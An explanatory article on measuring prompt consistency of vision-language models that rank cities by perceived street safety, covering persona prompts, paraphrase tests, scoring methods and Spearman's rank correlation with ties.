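# Testing whether a vision-language model's rankings hold across prompt wordings: rank correlations and differences from a neutral baseline

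## What prompt consistency means for a ranking made by a vision-language model

A vision-language model, which some papers call a multimodal large language model, is an AI model that takes an image and a written instruction, the prompt, and produces text. Researchers use these models to judge large collections of photographs, for example by asking whether the place in each street view looks safe. They then average the answers by city or district and rank the places. Prompt consistency is the degree to which the results stay the same when the prompt's wording changes but the images do not.

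In *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception* (2025, since revised), Beneduce, Lepri and Luca gave four models a street view from Tokyo and asked each to classify the area as Safe or Unsafe and justify its choice with three keywords. When the prompt named no observer, all four models answered Safe, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 cited a well-maintained road and organized traffic. When told to answer as an elderly person, GPT-5.1 labelled the same image Unsafe, citing heavy traffic, no sidewalks and the shadow of an underpass. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite also switched from Safe to Unsafe, and its keywords went from "well-lit" to "poor lighting".

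Both models also answered Unsafe as a young person and went back to Safe as a middle-aged one. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large open model, changed its label only for the elderly person. LLaVA 1.6, a small open model, answered Safe every time.

A label can also change from Unsafe to Safe. For an industrial street in Toronto, GPT-5.1 answered Unsafe when the prompt named no observer and Safe when it answered as a White or Caucasian person. Beneduce and colleagues picked these images as illustrations, so the images show that a label can change but not how often it does. The keywords also need careful interpretation, because a model generates them along with the label and they may be justifications after the fact.

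To get from such labels to a ranking takes a little arithmetic. Call each image an item, and call the set of items that the researcher averages together a group; here the groups are cities. For a prompt p and a city c, the unsafe rate is

unsafe rate(p, c) = 100 × (images of c labelled Unsafe under p) ÷ (all images of c).

If the researcher runs the model more than once, the rate is the mean over the runs. Sorting the cities by this rate gives the ranking under prompt p. One image that changes from Safe to Unsafe in every run raises the rate by about 1.8 percentage points for Tokyo, which has 57 images in the study, and by 20 points for Amsterdam, which has five.

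### Label, level and order

A model's consistency across prompts can therefore mean at least three things. The prompt wording might change the labels of individual images, the level of a city (its unsafe rate), or the order of the cities. People tend to confuse these, but consistency in one does not reliably predict consistency in the others.

In a hypothetical test, a model labels 20 images from each of three cities, A, B and C, using a baseline prompt and three alternatives. With the "stricter" prompt, it labels four more images Unsafe in every city than with the baseline. With the "reshuffling" prompt, it removes the Unsafe label from every image that had it and gives the label to an equal number of other images in the same city. With the "reversing" prompt, it labels eight more images Unsafe in A and eight fewer in C.

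| Prompt | Unsafe rate in A | in B | in C | Labels changed, of 60 | Order, least to most unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10% | 30% | 50% | – | A, B, C |
| Stricter | 30% | 50% | 70% | 12 | A, B, C |
| Reshuffling | 10% | 30% | 50% | 36 | A, B, C |
| Reversing | 50% | 30% | 10% | 16 | C, B, A |

The reshuffling prompt changes more than half of all labels but doesn't change the rates or the ranking. The reversing prompt reverses the ranking, even though it changes fewer than half as many labels. The average over the three cities stays at 30%, so an analyst who checked only that average would report no change.

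If no label changes, no city's rate changes, and if no rate changes, the ranking stays the same, but neither implication holds in reverse. When labels do change, the effect on the ranking depends on which cities' labels flip and how far apart the cities' rates were. Toronto and Tokyo, for example, each have 57 images in the study. If one were ahead of the other by a single Unsafe label, two flips would be enough to make them trade places, while a city 30 points clear of its neighbours could keep its rank after many flips.

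A prompt that only makes the model more cautious can still change the ranking of cities. Suppose a model answers Unsafe whenever a street looks worse than some cut-off, and a new prompt lowers that cut-off equally for all images. A city where 30% of the streets are plainly bad and the rest plainly pleasant will stay at 30% Unsafe. A city where 20% are plainly bad and most of the others are borderline may rise from 20% to 80% and overtake it. Every changed answer goes in the same direction, but the order changes because the cities differ in how many borderline streets they have.

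Whether a change in the ranking is a fault depends on what the new prompt asks. A paraphrase is meant to leave the question as it was, so it gives the model no reason to answer differently. An instruction to answer as someone else may well give it one, since people differ in how they perceive cities. Quintana, Gu and colleagues (2025) report such differences in *Global urban visual perception varies across demographics and personalities*. A model that gave identical answers for a young woman and an elderly man would be perfectly consistent but might be wrong about both.

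### The images, the models and the prompts

Most of the statistics for testing a ranking can be illustrated with the study that supplied the Tokyo image. Its images come from Place Pulse 2.0, a public dataset that Dubey, Naik and colleagues describe in *Deep Learning the City* (2016). They laid a uniform grid over 56 cities in 28 countries and collected 110,988 Google Street View images dating from 2007 to 2012. They then showed online volunteers pairs of images and asked one of six questions about each pair, such as "Which place looks safer?" Between May 2013 and February 2016, 81,630 volunteers made 1,169,078 comparisons, 370,134 of them on safety. Nearly a third of the volunteers were in the United States and more than a fifth in India. The votes record how streets look to people on the internet, not crime or what residents feel.

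Beneduce and colleagues turned the pairwise votes into a score for each image with TrueSkill, an algorithm that Microsoft developed to rate players of multiplayer games. It treats each comparison as a match between two images, raising the winner's rating and lowering the loser's, and both ratings become more certain as matches accumulate. Ratings based on few matches are unstable, and even the safety question drew fewer than eight votes per image on average. The researchers therefore kept only images with at least 22 safety votes, a threshold taken from earlier work on survey design. That left 1,530 images, about 1.4% of the dataset, still spread over all 56 cities. They split these at the median human-vote score into 751 Safe and 779 Unsafe images.

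A test of prompt consistency compares a model's rankings under different prompt wordings, so it does not use those human labels. They are needed only later, to check whether the model is right. The filter does affect the consistency test, because it determines how many images each city has. New York keeps 60, while Amsterdam and Copenhagen keep five each. The researchers give each city equal weight when they average over cities (a city-macro average), so Amsterdam's five images count as much as New York's 60.

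The four models are the ones in the Tokyo example: GPT-5.1, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and the version of LLaVA 1.6 with 7 billion parameters. All of them are older than the strongest models of December 2026, and the findings may not hold for their successors. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, to 0.1, close to the minimum. They ran every model twice under every prompt to see how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.

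There are twelve prompts. One is the neutral prompt, which serves as the baseline and specifies no observer. It asks for a classification "based on visible indicators of security, safety, and livability from an individual perspective". "Neutral" is a name for the wording only, and it carries no promise that the answers are unbiased. The other eleven are persona prompts, which instruct the model to answer as a described person:

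- male or female;
- young, middle-aged or elderly;
- White/Caucasian, Asian/Pacific Islander, Hispanic/Latino, Middle Eastern/North African, Black/African American, or Native American/Alaska Native.

Each persona prompt describes the person by a single attribute. In the main experiment, the prompts don't state the elderly person's gender or the female person's age.

Four models labeled 1,530 images under each of twelve prompts in two runs, which gives 146,880 labels. This total excludes a repeat of the neutral prompt that accompanied the race and ethnicity prompts.

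The full prompts in Beneduce and colleagues' appendix differ in more than the opening sentence, which the methods section describes as the only variation. The age prompt begins "Assume the role of a" young, middle-aged or elderly person, replaces the neutral prompt's "individual perspective" with that of "someone of your age", and adds the sentence "Consider how someone of your age would perceive the area." The gender prompt and the race and ethnicity prompt follow the same pattern, except that the latter's added sentence has "might perceive" instead of "would perceive". Smaller differences include the request for keywords, which should reflect the "visible evidence" in the neutral prompt and the "observed evidence" in the persona prompts.

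These details limit what a comparison can establish. The male and female prompts differ only in the gender they specify, so any difference between their results comes from that word or from chance variation between runs. The elderly prompt adds the word "elderly" to the neutral prompt, but it also assigns the model a role and explicitly asks it to think about how someone would perceive the place. That request might lead a model to give more cautious answers regardless of who the person is. None of the twelve prompts asks the model to take the role of an unspecified person, so the effect of the word "elderly" can't be separated from the effect of the role and the request.

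The study uses a separate measure for each of the three questions: the share of images that keep the label they got under the neutral prompt, the difference in unsafe rate from the neutral prompt, and a rank correlation between the two city rankings.

### Who relies on the label, the level or the order

Urban researchers were using such scores well before vision-language models existed. Streetscore, an algorithm trained on an earlier and smaller Place Pulse dataset, rated streets in 21 American cities. Dubey and colleagues list studies that used those ratings to examine historic preservation districts, neighbourhood change over time and the effect of urban design on perceived safety. Such an algorithm learns from human votes and has no prompt. With a vision-language model, the user writes the question and so partly defines what the map measures. Perez and Fusco (2025), in *Streetscape Analysis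 with Generative AI (SAGAI)*, present this as a convenience. Their workflow turns street images into spatial indicators through prompts that the user can customize. This freedom also means that two analysts with the same images and model may produce different maps.

How much harm this does depends on how the ranking is used. Published league tables depend on the order. Budapesti Corvinus Egyetem's *Budapest központja a tíz legvonzóbb belváros között egy nemzetközi MI-rangsorban* (2026), a press release from Corvinus University of Budapest, presents an AI ranking of 150 cities based on more than three million street views and seven criteria, including the sense of safety. Budapest's centre, within a radius of two kilometres, came tenth, while the city as a whole came 42nd, according to Euronews' *What makes a city attractive?* (2026). The gap comes from whether city centres or whole cities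 are compared, which both announcements state. If the wording of a prompt caused a gap of that size, readers could not see it unless somebody had run a second wording and published the result.

A city government with a fixed budget for street lighting might also use the ranking, starting with the districts at the top. If it instead promised to act wherever more than 30% of images look unsafe, it would depend on the percentages themselves, and a more cautious prompt could double the number of districts that qualify without changing the ranking. *Safer Places*, a UT Austin project that trains AI models on people's safety ratings, aims to produce measures of perceived safety that can inform planning and design. Planners could use such measures in either way.

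Other uses depend on the result for a single image. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) uses safety estimates from street images to choose walking routes. One wrong estimate can send a pedestrian down the wrong street, even if the estimates are good on average across the city. Data-Smart City Solutions' *New Tools to Improve the Quality of City Spaces* describes two cities that use cameras and vision-language AI to find abandoned cars and code violations. An owner who receives a notice would want to know whether that property would have passed under another prompt wording, which the stability of the citywide ranking doesn't show.

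When a ranking compares cities, a default prompt wording may also be mistaken for a neutral one. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models*, warn of a "systematic risk" in treating AI as a neutral tool when its outputs are used to compare or represent cities. Beneduce and colleagues ask researchers to report which observer their prompt assumes, test whether the conclusions change across personas, and check the outputs against judgements collected locally. They add that where the outputs could influence planning priorities or funding, the affected communities should take part in the checks.

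## Choosing the prompt wordings to compare

The persona prompts in the street-view study can't show whether the city ranking would stay the same after a change that nobody expects to matter, such as using a synonym or swapping the order of the two answer options. Published tests use four main kinds of change. The table lists them from mildest to most drastic, with invented street-view examples.

| Kind of change | Example | Should the answer change? |
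|---|---|---|
| Format and answer order | "Safe or Unsafe" becomes "Unsafe or Safe" | No |
| Paraphrase | "Does this street look safe?" becomes "Does this street appear safe?" | No |
| Surrounding task | The model answers the same question while writing a travel guide | Usually not, though the intended reader may matter |
| Persona | The model answers as an elderly person | Possibly, for some images |

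Changing only the format of a prompt leaves the question the same, so any change in the ranking comes from the layout. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *Flaw or Artifact?* that numbering the answer options instead of lettering them reversed the order of four open text models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Reformatting is an easy test for a ranking of cities, because most analysts who ask the question again will also change the wording.

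Paraphrases test whether the ranking depends on one analyst's phrasing. Readers of a published league table tend to assume that it doesn't. A further test keeps the question the same but places it in the middle of another task. If the ranking also holds there, that would suggest that a ranking obtained with a bare test prompt carries over to an application built on the same model.

*PARC* (Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues, 2025) defines consistency by how a new wording affects the meaning of the prompt. If the new wording keeps the meaning, a consistent model gives the same answer. If it reverses the meaning, as from "What is red?" to "What is not red?", a consistent model changes its answer. Neither rule applies to a persona, so neither stability nor change counts as a pass, because nobody can say in advance whether an elderly person's answer about a given street should differ.

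Paraphrases are also useful in a persona study, to measure how much ordinary rewording changes the results. If it shifts a city's unsafe rate by five points, a five-point shift under the elderly prompt is no evidence that the word "elderly" had any effect.

### Paraphrases in vision-language models

Schmalfuss and colleagues tested 22 vision-language models from seven families on seven sets of multiple-choice questions about images. They used eleven variations, six of the question and five of the picture. Three of the six rephrase the question as an instruction, shorten it or make it wordier, without changing the correct answer. The other three change the answer by adding "not", substituting an antonym or swapping "more" and "less". Blurring the picture, brightening it or rotating it 90 degrees keeps the answer the same, while swapping two images or replacing one of them changes it.

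The most damaging variations were mostly those that change the expected answer, such as negation. The models handled rewordings that keep the same answer better, which is mildly encouraging for rankings meant to hold across paraphrases. The errors with negation are a reason to leave "not" out of a set of paraphrases. If an analyst asks "Is this street not safe?" and counts each yes as Unsafe, a model that misses the "not" will answer yes for the safe streets, which will flip every label and reverse the ranking of cities.

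Models from the same family tended to have similar weaknesses, and the InternVL2 family was the most robust. All 22 models date from 2023 and 2024. The study tested them on questions with known answers, not on ranking groups of images.

*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) measures how often rewording a question changes a model's yes/no answer about a chest X-ray. It pairs 26,850 questions with 92,856 paraphrases, using 9,785 images from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Eight models answered the full set of American questions. RadFM, a radiology model from 2023, changed its answer in 36.8% of cases, while the other seven ranged from 3.3%, for a fine-tuned version of Google's MedGemma-4B, to 13.3%.

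The type of rewording also mattered. Synonyms, such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax", flipped 6–8% of answers, restructured sentences flipped 10–15%, and changes such as "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?" flipped 25–35%. Sadanandan and Behzadan treat these last pairs as equivalent, which is debatable. A faint shadow can be a sign of pneumonia in someone who turns out not to have it, so some of the flips may be sensible answers to a slightly different question. Similarly, a model could reasonably report graffiti as a sign that a street is unsafe and still call the street safe.

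A low flip rate doesn't prove that a model is using the image. When the researchers replaced the X-ray with a plain grey image, MedGemma-27B still gave the same answer to 85.0% of questions about whether a finding was present. Its flip rate on those questions was 9.4%. The smaller MedGemma-4B flipped more often, at 18.2%, but kept only 66.4% of its answers without the X-ray. Of these two models, the more consistent one was less affected by losing the X-ray, but CheXagent doesn't fit that pattern. It had the most flips (28.1%) yet kept 71.2% of its answers on a grey image, more than MedGemma-4B did. A model may therefore be consistent because it ignores the image, but three models are too few to establish how common that is.

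For a city ranking, the equivalent shortcut would be a prompt that names the city. The model could then rank the cities very consistently by reputation, without using the photographs. The prompts in the street-view study avoid this because none of them mentions where the image comes from.

### Unstable answers or unstable scoring

Hua and colleagues argue that some of the prompt sensitivity reported in the literature may come from two common methods of scoring answers. Log-likelihood scoring compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options instead of having it write an answer. Rigid answer matching searches the model's text for an expected string and marks a correct answer wrong if the model phrases it differently.

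They ran seven language models on six text-only benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each, and compared the usual scoring with an LLM judge, a second language model that decides whether an answer matches the correct one in meaning. On ARC-Challenge they ranked four open models under each template and correlated the rankings. The mean correlation, which would be 1 for identical rankings, was 0.30 with log-likelihood scoring and 0.92 with the judge. Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation across templates of 0.28 with log-likelihood scoring and 0.005 with the judge. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, their rule-based scorer could recognise equivalent expressions, and both methods gave a correlation of 0.96. Crude scoring therefore caused the unstable rankings, and either a judge or a better rule-based scorer can avoid it.

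Their data still show some prompt sensitivity. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the correlation for the same four models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. The researchers also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. The answers were all right or all wrong for 73% of the questions. Correctness depended on the template for the other 27%, a share that rose to 48% on GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues take these figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact. They seem better evidence that average accuracy can hold steady while a fair number of individual answers change.

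The objection applies to some image studies more than others. Schmalfuss and colleagues compute a model's certainty from the probabilities of the answer options, so the objection applies to their certainty scores and the reliability scores built on them. Sadanandan and Behzadan look for keywords in the model's answers, counting "visible" as a yes and "no" as a no. "No fracture is visible" contains both, so some apparent flips could be misreadings of such sentences.

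The street-view study leaves little room for scoring errors, because the model has to put "Safe" or "Unsafe" in a fixed field and a consistency test has no correct answer to match. If a persona really does make the model write a different label, better scoring won't remove that effect. Hua and colleagues found stability on factual questions, but that doesn't show whether labels for borderline streets are stable too, since no fact determines the answer.

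### Rewording compared with a new surrounding task

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, measured the effects of both paraphrase and surrounding task, though only with text. They asked language models to choose between two countries on six traits, from "better vibes" to life expectancy, for all 105 pairs of 15 countries. They posed the question either on its own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. For each trait and context, they ran every pair 20 times in each order, a total of 126,000 prompts per model, and ranked the countries by wins and losses.

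To compare two contexts on one trait, the researchers tested whether the model's choices across the 105 country pairs differed significantly between the contexts. They left out the choices that changed when the two countries swapped places, about a fifth of the total. For Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, 22 of 60 comparisons between contexts (37%) were significant. When they kept the context and paraphrased the question, 3 of 30 comparisons (10%) were significant. When they changed the temperature, 8 of 150 (5%) were.

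At the usual threshold of one in twenty, one or two of the 30 paraphrase tests and about three of the 60 context tests would be significant by chance. The paraphrase effect is therefore hard to distinguish from chance, but the context effect is clearly real. The percentages count significant tests rather than measure the size of the effect, so they don't show that a new context moves a country almost four times as far as a paraphrase does.

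The paraphrase comparison covers only this model. Across all five models, the number of significant context comparisons ranged from 15 of 60 for Llama-3.1-8B to 33 of 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Subjective traits were somewhat more sensitive to context, with 40% of comparisons significant, against 31% for the two factual traits. Perceived safety is also subjective, so a ranking of streets by safety might be similarly sensitive, but this is unconfirmed because the study used no images.

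In a second experiment, the models chose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 50, such as saving a life in a given region or receiving a sum of money. The rankings from different contexts correlated at 0.96 on average, but about 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Much of the agreement came from easy contrasts, such as saving a life against owing money. Among the outcomes about human life, the correlation between the least similar pair of contexts was only 0.71, averaged over the five models.

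These results suggest that testing a city ranking with synonyms alone is not enough. If the scores will be used in a planning report or a route planner, at least one test prompt should ask the question as part of that task.

### An instruction about doubt

A prompt may also include instructions for when the model is unsure, which can be easy to overlook beside the persona. Every prompt in the first version of the street-view study, which Beneduce and colleagues posted in March 2025, had such instructions, but the revised prompts have none. The model was to avoid assuming safety without "clear, strong, and visible evidence", lean towards Unsafe if it saw prominent risks, and consider how several bad signs add up.

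LLaVA 1.6 is the only model in both versions. In the first version, the elderly persona gave an average unsafe rate of 65.8%, 32.2 points above the neutral prompt's, so the neutral rate must have been about 33.6%. In the revised version, the neutral rate is 5.5%. The female persona raised LLaVA's unsafe rate in both versions, by 15.2 points in the first and 7.1 in the revised one.

The missing instruction may well explain much of the fall from 33.6% to 5.5%, but Beneduce and colleagues made other changes at the same time. The revised version requires at least 22 votes per image, while the first set no minimum. The first prompt also asked the model for a sentence explaining its choice, in addition to the keywords. The researchers also replaced 32 nationality personas with the six for race and ethnicity, and moved the line between Safe and Unsafe in the human scores from the mean to the median,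 but neither change could affect LLaVA's neutral answers. Running the old neutral prompt on the new images would show how much of the fall comes from the wording.

Within each version, every persona gets the same instruction about doubt, so comparisons between personas are fair in that respect. But a paraphrase can change that instruction. If its writer cuts "lean towards Unsafe" as padding, the new prompt has a different cut-off, and any change in the ranking will look like sensitivity to wording.

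### How many paraphrases, and how to check them

The number of paraphrases needed depends partly on what the test should catch. If one in ten reasonable wordings would upset the ranking, a random sample of three would include none of them 73% of the time, a sample of twelve 28% of the time, and a sample of thirty about 4% of the time. Fewer paraphrases are enough if the aim is only to estimate typical variation. Hua and colleagues found that twelve templates gave nearly the same ranking consistency on ARC-Challenge as more than a hundred.

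Testing twelve wordings of the neutral prompt is feasible for the street views. Running each wording twice on the 1,530 images takes 36,720 answers per model, as many as the twelve prompts in the persona experiment. Rewording the persona prompts as well would be more informative, because the effect of "elderly" might depend on the phrase "Assume the role of". Four wordings of each of the twelve prompts would take 146,880 answers per model.

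The number of paraphrases has to appear next to the result, because the flip rate can depend on it. Sadanandan and Behzadan's methods section defines the flip rate as the share of questions for which at least one paraphrase changes the answer, but their main results table gives a rate for each paraphrase. The two rates can differ widely. If each of four paraphrases independently flips 5% of the answers, 18.5% of the questions will have at least one flip. Under the at-least-one definition, adding paraphrases can therefore make any model look less stable. The difference in definitions may be why MedGemma-4B has a flip rate of 6.7% in the main table and 18.2% in the test with grey images, although the second figure also covers a narrower set of questions.

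Schmalfuss and colleagues, Hua and colleagues, and Sadanandan and Behzadan all used a language model to write their rewordings. This is easy, but a single model tends to reuse certain phrasings, so a dozen of its rewordings may be closer to each other than to what another analyst would ask. Prompts from other published studies would add variety, as would a few written by people who haven't seen the original prompt.

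Someone then has to check that each paraphrase keeps the original meaning. Sadanandan and Behzadan had GPT-4 write five or six paraphrases per question and kept a paraphrase only if it would get the same yes/no answer as the original for every possible X-ray. GPT-5-mini applied this rule, and Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with its decisions on 458 of 500 pairs. The check rejected 93.3% of the paraphrases that used negation. Two language models can make the same mistake, though, and the "any sign of" pairs passed the check.

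The rule also works well for streets. A paraphrase fails if one can think of a photograph that a careful person would label Safe under one wording and Unsafe under the other. "Would you feel safe walking here at night?" fails because it specifies night. Removing "livability" from the neutral prompt also fails, because a street can be bleak without being dangerous.

A numerical similarity score can't replace this check. Software can convert two sentences into lists of numbers and measure how close they are, and researchers sometimes keep every paraphrase that scores above some threshold. In the X-ray study, the average similarity was 0.966 for pairs that flipped the answer and 0.969 for pairs that didn't, so no threshold would separate the two groups well.

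### Labels, scores and pairs

The format of the answer limits what a test can detect. A binary label is simple to count, but it is the same for a street that barely passes and one that passes easily. It also produces ties when a model rarely uses one of the labels. Under the neutral prompt, LLaVA labelled all ten images from Amsterdam and Copenhagen Safe, so the two cities tie at an unsafe rate of zero.

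A score from 0 to 100 would separate the borderline streets from the pleasant ones if the model uses the full range. Trhlik and colleagues note that language models have difficulty applying absolute rating scales consistently. If a model gives almost every street 70 or 80, the finer scale adds little precision, and a new wording could shift all the scores even if the model's assessment of each street stayed the same.

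Asking which of two streets looks safer removes the scale and the cut-off, which a cautious prompt could lower. The Place Pulse volunteers made the same kind of choice. But these choices only rank the streets, so a planner cannot use them to find out what share looks unsafe. The 1,530 images also form about 1.17 million pairs, and each pair should be run in both orders because some answers depend on which image comes first. In practice, the researcher would have to sample the pairs.

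Whichever format the researcher picks, it should stay fixed while the wording varies. Even adding "Unsure" as a third option makes two prompts hard to compare, because it changes how often a guess succeeds or two random answers agree. Schmalfuss and colleagues correct for such differences by rescaling each score that is above chance:

calibrated score = (score − chance) ÷ (1 − chance).

Calibrating scores for chance can reverse which version of a question a model seems to handle better. Suppose a model gets 70% right on questions with three options and one correct answer, and 80% on the negated versions, which have two correct answers. Chance is one third for the original questions and two thirds for the negated ones, so the calibrated scores are 0.55 and 0.40. The researchers saw a reversal of this kind on MMBench, one of their seven sets of questions.

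### Missing answers, and deciding in advance

Models sometimes refuse, hedge or go off topic. Sadanandan and Behzadan discarded between 3.2% and 8.7% of responses for such reasons, depending on the model. These shares are as large as the flip rates of their most consistent models, so how missing answers are handled could change the conclusion. When a rewording changes a model's answer from "yes" to "cannot determine", the flip rate doesn't count the change, even though the wording caused it.

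If a model labels 20 of a city's 50 images Unsafe and 25 Safe, and gives no usable answer for the other five, dropping those five gives an unsafe rate of 44%. The rate would be 40% if all five were Safe and 50% if all five were Unsafe, a ten-point range that is enough to reorder many cities. A persona prompt could also easily produce more refusals than the neutral one, and if the refusals were dropped, the analyst would be comparing the prompts on different sets of images. It is safer to report the missing answers separately for each prompt and city, and to check whether the ranking holds at both extremes.

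A model can also return a valid label with keywords that don't describe the image. Answering as a Native American person, LLaVA labelled the industrial street in Toronto Unsafe and gave the keywords "Native American, Alaska Native, Unsafe". Beneduce and colleagues kept such outputs, which seems right, since removing them would hide a case where the model may have based its answer on the persona instead of the image.

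The researcher should choose the wordings, the baseline, the answer format, the rule for unusable answers and the deciding statistic before seeing any ranking. Trying twenty paraphrases and publishing the five that agree can make almost any ranking look stable. Selection can just as easily exaggerate sensitivity. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 only on the 500 questions that had caused the most flips across models, and found flip rates of 19.3% and 22.8% on the American images. Those rates aren't comparable with the rates of 3.3% and 36.8% for models that answered the full set.

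## Comparing rankings with Spearman's rank correlation

After the model has labelled every image under every wording, each prompt has a list of unsafe rates, one per city. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ (rho), compares two of these lists and gives a single number that depends only on the order of the cities. It is 1 if both prompts put the cities in the same order, -1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

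The calculation has three steps:

1. Compute each city's unsafe rate under both prompts, using the same images.
2. For each prompt separately, rank the cities from the lowest rate to the highest. Cities with equal rates share the average of the places they take up, so two cities tied for third and fourth place both get rank 3.5.
3. Compute the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two columns of ranks.

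If rᵢ and sᵢ are the ranks of city i under the two prompts, and r̄ and s̄ are the average ranks, then

ρ = Σ(rᵢ − r̄)(sᵢ − s̄) ÷ √[Σ(rᵢ − r̄)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²].

The top of the fraction is large when cities that rank high under one prompt also rank high under the other. The bottom scales the result to between -1 and 1. SAS, a widely used statistics package, uses this formula and gives tied values the average of their ranks, according to its manual page, *The CORR Procedure*.

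### The short formula

Many textbooks and papers print a shorter version, in which dᵢ = rᵢ − sᵢ is the number of places that city i moves and n is the number of cities:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)).

This follows from the definition when neither ranking contains ties. Each ranking then consists of the whole numbers from 1 to n in some order. Their average is (n + 1)/2, and their squared distances from that average always add up to the same total, V = n(n² − 1)/12. Since both rankings have the same average, dᵢ equals (rᵢ − r̄) − (sᵢ − s̄). Squaring this and adding up over the cities gives

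Σd² = V + V − 2C,

where C is the top of the fraction in the definition. So C = V − Σd²/2. The bottom of the fraction is V, which makes ρ = C/V = 1 − Σd²/(2V), and putting in the value of V gives the short formula.

A small example with six cities shows what ρ registers.

| Prompt | A | B | C | D | E | F | Average difference from neutral | ρ with neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | – | – |
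| All higher | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | +20 points | 1 |
| Neighbours swapped | 20% | 10% | 40% | 30% | 60% | 50% | 0 | 0.83 |

The second prompt raises every city's rate by 20 points without changing the order, so ρ is 1. Under the third prompt, every city swaps places with one ranked next to it. Each rank difference d is 1 or -1, so Σd² is 6 and ρ = 1 − 36/210 = 0.83. The average rate does not change.

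The size of the gaps between the cities' rates has no effect on ρ either. If the neutral rates had been 10.0%, 10.1%, 10.2% and so on, the same three swaps would still give 0.83, even though no rate would have changed by more than 0.1 percentage points.

### What ties do to the calculation

Now suppose a model labels almost everything Safe. Under the neutral prompt, city A has an unsafe rate of 10% and the other five cities have 0%. Under a second prompt, B has 10% and the other five have 0%. In each case, the five tied cities share rank 3, the average of places 1 to 5, and the remaining city has rank 6. A therefore falls from 6 to 3, B rises from 3 to 6, and the others stay at 3.

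The average rank is 3.5, and the squared distances from it add up to 7.5 in each ranking, instead of the 17.5 that the short formula assumes. The numerator in the definition of ρ is −1.5, so the correct value is −1.5/7.5 = −0.20. A slightly negative value makes sense because each prompt singled out a different city. With Σd² = 18, the short formula gives ρ = 1 − 108/210 = 0.49, which looks like moderate agreement.

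The short formula goes wrong because it assumes that V is still 17.5. A group of t tied cities lowers the sum of squares by (t³ − t)/12, which is 10 for a group of five. SOWISO's *Association and Correlation*, a university course page, allows the short formula only when there are no tied ranks. NAG's *G02BNF*, the documentation of a numerical software routine, gives a closed formula that corrects for ties, and this formula also gives -0.20 here. It is easier, though, to let the software correlate the averaged ranks.

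Breaking ties by the order in which the cities appear in the file, an option in some ranking functions, can be even worse. If the file lists A and B last, the four other cities get ranks 1 to 4 under both prompts. The prompts then seem to agree perfectly on those four cities, and ρ is 0.94, but that agreement comes entirely from the file order.

Breaking ties at random avoids this problem, and repeating it shows how much the ties matter. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) ranked households seeking homelessness services by official vulnerability scores, many of which were tied. They broke the ties at random ten times for each ranking, and any two of the resulting versions correlated above 0.98, so ties had little effect in their data.

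### The city rankings under eleven personas

Beneduce and colleagues correlated each persona's ranking of the 56 cities with the neutral one.

| Persona | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | GPT-5.1 | LLaVA 1.6 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Female | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Young | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Middle-aged | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
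| Elderly | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| White/Caucasian | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Asian/Pacific Islander | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Hispanic/Latino | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Middle Eastern/North African | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Black/African American | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Native American | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Mean | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

The researchers conclude that personas change the level of perceived unsafety "while largely preserving the relative ordering of cities". Whether 0.90 deserves that description is hard to judge from the number alone, and published scales disagree about which correlations count as strong. Turning the short formula around gives something more tangible, the typical number of places that a city moves:

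typical shift = √[(1 − ρ)(n² − 1) ÷ 6].

The typical shift is a root-mean-square, so large shifts count for more than they would in a plain average. For 56 cities, it is about 4 places when ρ is 0.97, 5.6 when ρ is 0.94 and 7.2 when ρ is 0.90. For two unrelated rankings, it would be about 23.

By this measure, the conclusion fits Qwen well, since its typical shift is 8 places or fewer for every persona. It fits GPT-5.1 less well, because the female persona's correlation of 0.77 corresponds to a typical shift of 11 places out of 56. GPT-5.1's mean is still 0.90 because the other ten values lie between 0.88 and 0.95. The persona that changes the ranking most also differs between models. It is the elderly person for Gemini, the female person for GPT-5.1, and the Native American person for Qwen and LLaVA.

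LLaVA's correlations are much lower, down to 0.54, which corresponds to a typical shift of more than 15 places. The researchers attribute the low correlations to ties. Under the neutral prompt, the model labels only 5.5% of images Unsafe, and the study's scores for individual cities imply that between 21 and 24 of the 56 cities have no Unsafe labels. In 21 cities, LLaVA recognised every Safe image, and the share of its Safe labels that were correct equals the city's share of Safe images, which is possible only if it labelled every image Safe.

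Beneduce and colleagues print the short formula and don't mention how they handled ties. They may not have used it, since common software applies the full definition. If they did, the error would be small. When two rankings have equally large ties, the short formula adds (1 − ρ) × T/V to the true value, where V is the sum of squares without ties and T is the amount by which the ties lower it. For a tie of 21 to 24 cities out of 56, T/V is between 5% and 8%, so a true ρ of 0.74 would come out at about 0.75 or 0.76. The error in the six-city example was so large because T/V was 57%.

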